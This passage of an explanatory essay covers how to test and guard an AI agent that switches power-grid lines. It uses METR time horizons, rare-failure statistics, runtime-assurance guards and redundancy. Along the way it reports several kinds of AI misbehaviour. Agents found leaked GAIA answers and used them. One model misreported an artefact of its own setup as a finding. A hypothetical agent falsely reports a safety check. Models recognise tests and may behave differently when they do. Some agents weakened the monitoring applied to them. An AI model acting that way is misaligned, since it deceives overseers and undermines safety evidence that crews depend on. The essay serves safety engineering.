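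The team concedes that the choice of measures is subjective. Repeating the same sequence of actions is desirable in a control room but not in a brainstorming tool, so they advise users to weight or drop measures according to the job. An equally weighted average makes little sense for the switching agent, because near-perfect tolerance of tool failures cannot make up for an inability to recognise its own mistakes. The team also warns that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, that each agent ran in only one software setup per benchmark, and that the language model judging safety makes errors. Setting randomness to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

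When the team audited its test software, it found another problem. Agents could reach the correct GAIA answers in three ways: a file in a folder they could read contained them, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases an agent went straight to one of these copies. The team closed all three routes before publishing the final version. A more capable agent would probably find more such routes, including some its testers had not thought of. METR uses both software and human reviewers to flag runs in its own tests where an agent may have cheated. Similarly, if the switching agent reported a safety check it had not made, its record would make it seem more reliable than it was.

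### METR's time horizon

METR measures an agent's reliability against the length of tasks. It pays skilled people to do each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The human testers are new to each task, so a regular employee would usually be quicker.

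Horizons have grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained too few long tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

An update in November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) concluded that the capabilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays some of the results from a report by *MIT Technology Review*. The original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities continued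 to grow exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in much of the switching agent's work. Reconnecting a line without checking the permit register usually does no harm, because the crew has usually left. An agent trained only on outcomes would be rewarded for restoring power quickly and learn to skip the check.

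Agents may also perform much worse in everyday work than the benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026), compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate in September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the companies' figures come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The exact ratios are not very reliable because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a different capability index, but the direction agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

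### Why the 99 percent horizon is unknown

A 50 percent success rate is too low for a control room, where 99 percent would be a bare minimum. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. One could instead extend a curve fitted to the existing data, but the result would depend mainly on the choice of curve.

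One candidate is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long equipment lasts. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as:

exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, every further minute carries the same risk. If k is below 1, the risk per minute falls, so most failures come early. Setting the formula to 50 percent and then to 99 percent, and dividing one result by the other, removes λ:

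99 percent horizon = 50 percent horizon × (−ln 0.99 ÷ ln 2)^(1/k) = 50 percent horizon × 0.0145^(1/k)

With a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the 99 percent horizon is about 14 minutes if k = 1 and about 50 seconds if k = 0.6. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed k = 1 as a reasonable starting assumption. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and clearly below 1 for every model.

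METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic. Hamilton found that it matched the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve for theoretical reasons but concludes that nobody knows which is right. The table applies all three assumptions to Opus 4.6's estimate and confidence interval, and to METR's 16-hour limit.

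| 50 percent horizon | Weibull, k = 1 | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic (20 times the previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5 minutes | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 12 hours | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 16 hours | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 66 hours | 57 minutes | 3 minutes | 68 minutes |

The last row is also a rough guide to the end of 2026. If a 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 68 hours by December. Even if that figure were exact, the 99 percent horizon could be either three minutes or over an hour.

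Most of the 99 percent horizons in the table are between 2 and 30 minutes, where the data are least informative. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Because an agent's success rate hardly changes across this range, a small error in the estimated rate can move the horizon from one end to the other. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had no usable measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in these times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

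The growth rate is better established. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, and METR expects the 99 percent horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50 and 80 percent horizons follow similar trends. At one doubling every four months, the twentyfold gap between the two curves is about 17 months of progress. A short 99 percent horizon may therefore not be a lasting obstacle, but this does not help an operator who must decide about a particular agent today.

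Engineers also can't extend these curves to the switching agent's target failure rate of one in ten million. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon and k = 1 give a task length of about 8 milliseconds, and k = 0.6 gives far less. No human task is that short, so engineers need some other source of evidence at such rates.

### The newest models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) judged the first round by the standards they apply to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. Hong (2026) then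 tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

In one failure from the first round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A control room operator has the same problem if an agent mistakes a fault in its own instruments for a fact about the network.

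Epoch's scores may understate progress because the staff remove tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That reliability is good enough for a chart because somebody looks at it before publication and a bad one wastes only a few minutes.

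### What these tests leave out of physical work

All of these tests ran on computers, mostly with tasks that have a clear end. When a run fails, the tester loses some money and has to restart. The switching agent would run continuously on equipment that wears out, and its targets are in failures per hour or per command. Repeating a task five times also reveals little about very rare failures, since even GAIA's 165 tasks yield only 825 ordinary runs per agent.

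The tests also mostly measure an agent alone, but an inconsistent agent behind a good guard may be safer than a consistent one that controls the switches directly. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks, which a grid operator has to expect.

Engineers could still apply the Princeton protocol to a simulated power network by running the same storm five times, rewording the dispatcher's instruction and comparing the order of the agent's commands. However, they would have to change the faults. The Princeton team made tools fail openly, with timeouts and error messages, and several agents scored a perfect 1.00. A stuck breaker indicator produces no error message, only a false reading that looks normal. A perfect score for coping with timeouts is no evidence that an agent would notice that the reading is false.

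## Testing for rare failures and the limits of testing

If testers run the hypothetical switching agent for a very long time and see no dangerous commands, they can put an upper limit on its failure rate, but they cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a command is dangerous, and assume that each command is independent of the others. The probability of n safe commands in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a limit at 95 percent confidence, the testers find the value of p at which such a clean run would have been only 5 percent likely:

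(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

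The 95 percent figure means that an agent with a failure rate of 3/n or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that an agent that passes is 95 percent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the agent beforehand.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the switching agent meets its target of at most one dangerous command in ten million, testers need 30 million commands without a dangerous one. At 10,000 commands a year, that takes 3,000 years at one site. For 99 percent confidence, they need 46 million commands, which takes 4,600 years. A first year without a dangerous command shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, so the agent could still be issuing up to three dangerous commands a year on average.

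Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that exactly met the target would have a 95 percent chance of failing by issuing at least one dangerous command during the 30 million. Even an agent ten times better than the target would fail about a quarter of the time. If testers allow one dangerous command, they need about 47 million commands in total.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

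Demonstrating aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour by testing would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and still 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

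Extrapolating from earlier failures would not have avoided the wait for the six programs Butler and Finelli studied. In this approach, developers fit a curve, called a reliability-growth model, to the failure rate as they find and fix bugs, then use it to predict the rate after the latest fix. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

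Frequent bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it helps less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces IBM data in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Littlewood considered it a more serious problem for safety work that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, because nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault could be. A cautious assessor therefore counts only the testing done since the latest fix. This makes it much harder to accumulate evidence about an AI agent, since its developers often correct it by retraining, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the error.

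Running several different programs side by side does not solve the problem either. Engineers would have to show that the programs rarely fail together, which takes just as much testing.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the requirement to a level that tests can verify or give up measuring whether software meets it. Littlewood and Strigini independently reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), listed the remaining choices: society can deploy a system with limited confidence that it meets its target, decline to deploy it, or set a less strict target at first and treat that openly as a decision about acceptable risk. They criticised aviation's software guidance for avoiding this choice by demanding a very low failure probability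 and then accepting weaker evidence because nobody could demonstrate one.

If a system has run for some period without failure and assessors know nothing else about it, Littlewood puts its chance of running equally long again without failure at about one half. After one year without failure, the switching agent would have about an even chance of a second. Engineers can still build a system that is more reliable than anyone can show before deployment. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent airliners bore out the safety claims made before the aircraft flew.

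The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported crashes of all kinds are far more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on that measure. Testing is therefore practical for frequent, minor failures but not for rare, fatal ones.

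### Where testing is practical

Some engineers think this pessimism has gone too far. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, wrote in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least some useful cases. His automated test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer would complete 30 million tests in about 50 minutes. The system could test every possible input to a small enough program.

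Ashmore also argued that leaving out an estimate of the software's failure rate does harm. He described a system that fails if one part breaks, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. Engineers who assign the software a failure rate that is far too low will spend their effort on the part that can bring down the system alone. A realistic estimate, even if wrong by a factor of ten, may show that the software and its backup are the weak point.

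The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station acts only on demand. Engineers put it through the kind of test needed to show fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands at 99 percent confidence, which takes 46,000 demands without a failure. The test was practical because the target is moderate and each demand is short. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the drafters of IEC 61508 highly recommend statistical testing at the strictest safety level but recognise that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

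The reliability that engineers can demonstrate by testing depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini are often credited with a universal numerical limit, but they never claimed one. The switching agent is easier to test than a flight computer. Its target failure rate, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, is slightly less strict than the range Butler and Finelli called ultrareliable. It also acts only about once an hour, whereas a flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that a very slow system could be shown to meet extreme targets if testers could run it much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, testing the agent on 30 million commands would take 35 days.

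An AI agent needs longer than that to think. If the switching agent took a minute over each command, the test would take 57 years on one computer, or three weeks with 1,000 copies running at once. That would be expensive, but a large grid company or its supplier could probably afford it. For this agent, the main obstacle is that the 30 million commands would go to a simulated network.

### What simulation assumes

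A simulated test needs an oracle, a program that decides whether each result was right. Ashmore had a formal specification to check answers against. The software that traces power through the network can serve as the oracle for the switching agent's main hazard. No such oracle exists for judging whether a storm plan is wise, so a test of this size covers only the outcomes that software can recognise.

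The simulation must also include the faults that occur in real operation. Testers place the simulated crews themselves, so they know where every crew is and must deliberately add errors to the permit register. If the simulated register is wrong once in 10,000 entries and the real one is wrong once in 500, a run of 30 million commands without a failure proves little. Littlewood and Strigini observed that when fast computers made long simulated tests possible, the main doubt shifted from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted.

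Testers can avoid simulation by running many copies in real service. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025) that RAND had assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and RAND's 275 million in about five months. Similarly, 3,000 networks using the switching agent would issue 30 million commands a year.

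The arithmetic is correct, but it holds only if every copy runs the same version under comparable conditions. More importantly, a fleet of this size is already a full deployment, so the public bears the risk during the test. If the agent's true rate were one dangerous command in 10,000, those networks would receive about 3,000 dangerous commands during the year-long safety test.

### Concentrating tests on dangerous conditions

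Most of the 30 million commands would be routine and given in good weather. Testers can learn more from each test with importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the switching agent's commands comes during a severe storm with several crews in the field. Testers simulate 30,000 storm commands and find six dangerous ones. Because storm commands make up only a thousandth of real ones, the storms' contribution to the overall rate is:

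(6 ÷ 30,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per command

That is twice the target, so the agent fails. An ordinary sample of 30,000 commands would have included only about 30 from storms and would almost certainly have missed the problem. If none of the 30,000 storm commands had been dangerous, the rule of three would have put the storms' contribution below 10⁻⁷, using only a thousandth of the original testing.

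This saving requires testers to know how common storms are and which conditions make failures likely. If one command in 200 comes during a storm, rather than one in 1,000, the same six failures imply a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. An agent that confuses two lines with similar names may also do so on a calm day, and the storm tests don't cover the 999 commands in every 1,000 that come outside storms. Engineers can often argue that a simple controller fails only under stress, but that argument is weaker for an agent whose errors may depend on the wording of a message.

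Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that developers already use importance sampling to test complete driverless systems. They add that such methods typically require detailed records, a validated simulation or a full statement of prior beliefs.

### Starting from prior evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they begin, which may come from design reviews, proofs about its simpler parts, or the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that distribution, and assessors can seldom justify its details.

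Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference that asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, along with a minimum rate that no real system could beat. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit p is at least:

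θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above p. A safe trial is slightly more likely if the rate is ε, so each one shifts some confidence towards ε.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND problem, with an engineering goal 100 times better than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars met this goal would need 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who was only 10 percent confident would need 476 million. For the switching agent, with a goal of 10⁻⁹ and a required limit of 10⁻⁷, the formula gives these figures for 95 percent confidence:

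| Prior confidence that the agent is 100 times better than required | Safe commands needed | Years at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 52 million | 5,200 |
| 50 percent | 30 million | 3,000 |
| 90 percent | 7.5 million | 750 |
| 95 percent | None | 0 |

Prior evidence reduces the testing needed only if it makes the assessor more than about 50 percent confident that the agent is far better than it needs to be. At 95 percent, the prior evidence alone supports the conclusion. Much of the argument therefore depends on the source of the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues would base it largely on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similarly verified systems later proved free of faults. No such record exists for a new kind of agent that controls the switches directly. A guard could supply some of this confidence. If it independently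 stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the agent itself would need to issue only 300,000 safe commands in testing.

Test evidence from one version of a system counts for less after an update. If one version of a driverless car has completed its 69 million miles, and assessors are 80 percent confident that the next version is no worse, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version would need another 170 million miles. It would need about 19 million if the assessors were 99 percent confident.

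Poor records can also make the result too favourable, even when the method is conservative. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. Their assessor starts with confidence about the monitor's total failure rate but has no evidence about how rare each kind of failure can be. After one failure, enough later successes restore 95 percent confidence if the log doesn't record which kind of failure it was. If the log does record the kind, no number of successes is enough, because the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. The switching agent's log should therefore distinguish a harmless refusal from a command that endangered a crew.

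### When the tests do not match the work

All of these methods assume that the tested situations represent the ones the system will meet in service. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in testing must be identical to the distribution in service, because one rare difference can invalidate the claim. They describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

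Testers can at least describe the inputs to a program that reads three numbers. An agent may read weather reports, maintenance notes and free-text messages from dispatchers, and no one can list the possible combinations. Introducing the agent also changes the work, because dispatchers may come to trust it and write shorter instructions, or save the difficult cases for it. Ten years of records from before its introduction would then represent its job poorly. A superintelligent agent could make those records even less representative by adopting switching plans that no human dispatcher has used, which would put the network into states missing from the records.

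Ladkin and Littlewood also require that each trial be independent of earlier ones and that testers detect every failure. Simple protection software meets the first requirement because it returns to the same starting state after each use. An agent that keeps notes does not return to that state, so if it writes down a wrong line name in March, hundreds of later commands may share the error. Testers can reset the agent and treat each complete job as one trial, but their result then applies only to an agent that the operator also resets between jobs. Failures are hard to detect in real service because, if the agent reconnects a line without checking and no crew happens to be on it, nobody is hurt and the log shows a success.

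### Agents that recognise a test

Reliability testing also assumes that the system behaves in the test as it will in service. Nobody had to defend this assumption for a relay or a flight computer, which can't tell a test from real use, but it needs defending for current AI models because they often can.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model remarked on being tested in roughly one in eight transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*,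 a review by a large international panel, concluded that models more commonly distinguished tests from deployment than before, and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

The rule of three treats every trial as a sample of behaviour in service, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. It might be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or less careful because no crew is actually working on the line. Recognising a test is not misconduct, and it may not change the agent's behaviour at all. Pilots know when they are in a simulator, and the training is still useful. But suppose the switching agent recognises 99 percent of its tests, and nobody can show that recognition leaves its behaviour unchanged. Then only 300,000 of the 30 million commands count as evidence about real work, and the limit rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times too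 high.

Some of the methods that save trials probably make it easier for an agent to recognise a test. A simulated month with 20 severe storms looks unrealistic, and so does a network that receives thousands of commands in an hour. Testers can make the simulation more realistic by replaying recorded events with their original timing and messages. They can also compare how the agent behaves when it remarks on being tested with how it behaves when it does not. Similar behaviour in both cases is reassuring but not conclusive, because an agent may recognise a test without remarking on it. A more capable agent could notice smaller inconsistencies, so testers will find it harder to establish that a superintelligent agent believed the test was real work.

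### What a successful test would support

If the switching agent completes its 30 million simulated commands without putting voltage on a line where a crew is working, its testers could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in ten million of its commands would do so. The claim covers only this version of the agent, with the tools and instructions it had in the test, when no more than two main lines are out of service and its readings are less than ten seconds old. It also assumes that storms, register errors and dispatchers' messages are as frequent in service as in the simulator, that the operator resets the agent's memory as the testers did, and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

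Real operation can check those last conditions only slowly. After a first year without failures at one site, evidence from operation alone would put the limit at 3 in 10,000, so the operator would still depend on the simulator for the remaining factor of 3,000.

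## Building guards, fallbacks and redundancy around the agent

The hypothetical switching agent needs a failure rate of one in ten million only if its commands reach the switches unchecked. If a guard blocks most of its dangerous commands, the agent can issue more of them and the network can still meet its target. Aircraft designers already pair a controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simpler one that they trust.

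### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha gave this arrangement its best-known form, the Simplex architecture. It backs up an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can verify, with a simple controller that is adequate and that engineers can verify. Switching logic checks the advanced controller's proposed actions and gives control to the simple one when necessary. In the terms used for the switching agent, the logic is the guard and the simple controller is the fallback. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, because the checking happens while the system runs.

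Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person took the fast program's place.

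Physical systems are harder to guard because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex checks whether the system could still recover after the command. It rejects any command that might make the system unstable and allows the rest.

A system can be within its limits and already beyond recovery. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. The logic must therefore act while the system is in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the simple controller can keep it within its limits from then on. Since the logic checks only at intervals, engineers commonly subtract a margin for how far the system could move between two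 checks.

Suppose an overloaded line on the example network takes 15 minutes to overheat, and a simple program needs 5 minutes to reduce the load. The program must start within 10 minutes, so if the logic checks once a minute, it should hand over to the program after nine. There is no such interval when a command would energize a line where a crew is working, so the logic has to block that command before it reaches the switch.

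Sha sets three conditions for the simple part. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, which must also run in time and work despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. The first condition is hard to meet when the complex part is an AI agent that can use software tools. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring applied to them. The switching agent's guard should therefore run on a machine that the agent cannot log in to.

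Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guard in runtime assurance does not depend on how the main controller works, so verifying the guard gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. This independence is especially useful for AI. Engineers need not verify the guard again when the main controller changes, whereas a retrained agent loses much of its own test record. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

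The fallback restricts what the main controller may do. Sha describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one could handle. An equivalent rule would forbid the switching agent from putting the network into any state that a dispatcher or a simple program could not manage. That would rule out plans that only a superintelligent agent could complete, which are part of the reason for using one.

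A more capable fallback would relax this restriction. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks safety during operation instead of requiring advance proof that the fallback is safe, so both controllers can be unverified neural networks. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety argument then depends on the checks and the aircraft model they use.

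### Guards in flight

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. When it predicts that an F-16 is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

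Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on a fleet of more than 600 F-16s. The system waits until the last moment to act, so it rarely gets in the pilot's way, and the pilot can override it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it can prevent 98 percent of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The switching agent's guard would have to miss far less than 2 percent of the accidents it is meant to prevent.

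Testers can trigger a guard on purpose, so they can collect evidence about it much faster than about the rare errors it guards against. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights. If all of them succeeded, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 530.

Auto GCAS protects human pilots, but the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School, has flown with machine-learning software in control. According to The Air Current, the aircraft kept an older system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the software fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could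 disengage the AI but never had to, Edwards Air Force Base reported. In February 2026, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* reported that test pilots still flew with the AI so they could disengage it if necessary.

The X-62A suggests that engineers can put an old, well-understood guard around a new, opaque controller without redesigning the guard, but a flight-test programme is too short to show how often the combination would fail.

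### Guards around language-model agents

Limits on an aircraft's height, speed and acceleration are easy to state, but it is harder to say which emails, file changes or purchases an agent should be allowed to make, and many of these actions cannot be undone. Designs for language-model agents therefore tend to include a check before each action. The tool-call filter that Doshi and colleagues designed for their calendar agent works like the switching logic of Simplex, but it needs no second controller because a calendar agent can usually just stop.

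The switching agent often can't, so it needs a working fallback, such as prewritten switching plans that a dispatcher can carry out without the agent. Somebody has to keep those plans up to date and practise them, or the fallback won't work when the agent fails.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) expect that when AI provides most of a system's function, the checking will probably need AI too. They except tasks where traditional software can check a solution found by AI. The power-tracing program does this for the switching agent's main hazard.

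### Dividing the target between agent and guard

Suppose the guard misses one dangerous command in 1,000, and its failures are independent of the agent's. The target of one dangerous command carried out in ten million then allows the agent to issue one in 10,000:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

By the rule of three, the agent must issue 30,000 commands without a dangerous one, which takes three years at one site instead of 3,000. The guard must stop every one of about 3,000 dangerous test commands. Each of these limits holds with 95 percent confidence, so confidence in both together may be only 90 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, testers need about 37,000 commands for the agent and 3,700 for the guard.

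This large saving depends on the agent and the guard failing independently. Both read the permit register, so if a dispatcher closes a permit while the crew is still on the line, the agent may reconnect the line and the guard will allow it. Suppose that a shared cause like this makes the guard miss 5 percent of the agent's dangerous commands. The agent issues about one dangerous command a year, so one gets through about every 20 years, which is about 50 times the target rate. Improving the guard in other respects would hardly help, because even a guard that never failed on its own would let dangerous commands through at this rate.

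The table shows how quickly a shared cause reduces the benefit. The second column assumes the agent issues one dangerous command in 10,000, and the third gives how much testing the agent would need to still meet the target.

| Dangerous commands in which a shared cause blinds the guard | Average time between dangerous commands that get through | Clean commands needed from the agent |
|---|---|---|
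| None | 1,000 years | 30,000 (3 years) |
| 0.1 percent | 500 years | 60,000 (6 years) |
| 1 percent | 91 years | 330,000 (33 years) |
| 5 percent | 20 years | 1.5 million (150 years) |
| 20 percent | 5 years | 6 million (600 years) |

Testing the guard may not reveal the problem. If testers write the 3,000 dangerous commands themselves and run them against an accurate register, the guard can stop all of them and still miss dangerous commands caused by register errors. A fair test would use dangerous commands that the agent issued and reproduce whatever caused them. But an agent that errs once in 10,000 commands has to issue 30 million to produce 3,000 errors, which is as many as testers needed without a guard. Butler and Finelli met the same obstacle with separately written programs.

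Engineers therefore need a reason other than testing to believe that the failures are independent. The best reason is probably that the guard gets its information from a different source. A mechanical lock that the crew puts on the switch works regardless of what is recorded in the register. The lock can still fail, such as when a crew forgets to fit it, but a dispatcher's mistake would not cause that failure.

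### Programs that failed together

In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. A system would run all the versions and take the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. Some railways and aircraft used two versions. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red. These responses were safe, but they didn't protect against both programs making the same mistake.

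Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each worked from the same specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, all 27 ran on the same million random cases.

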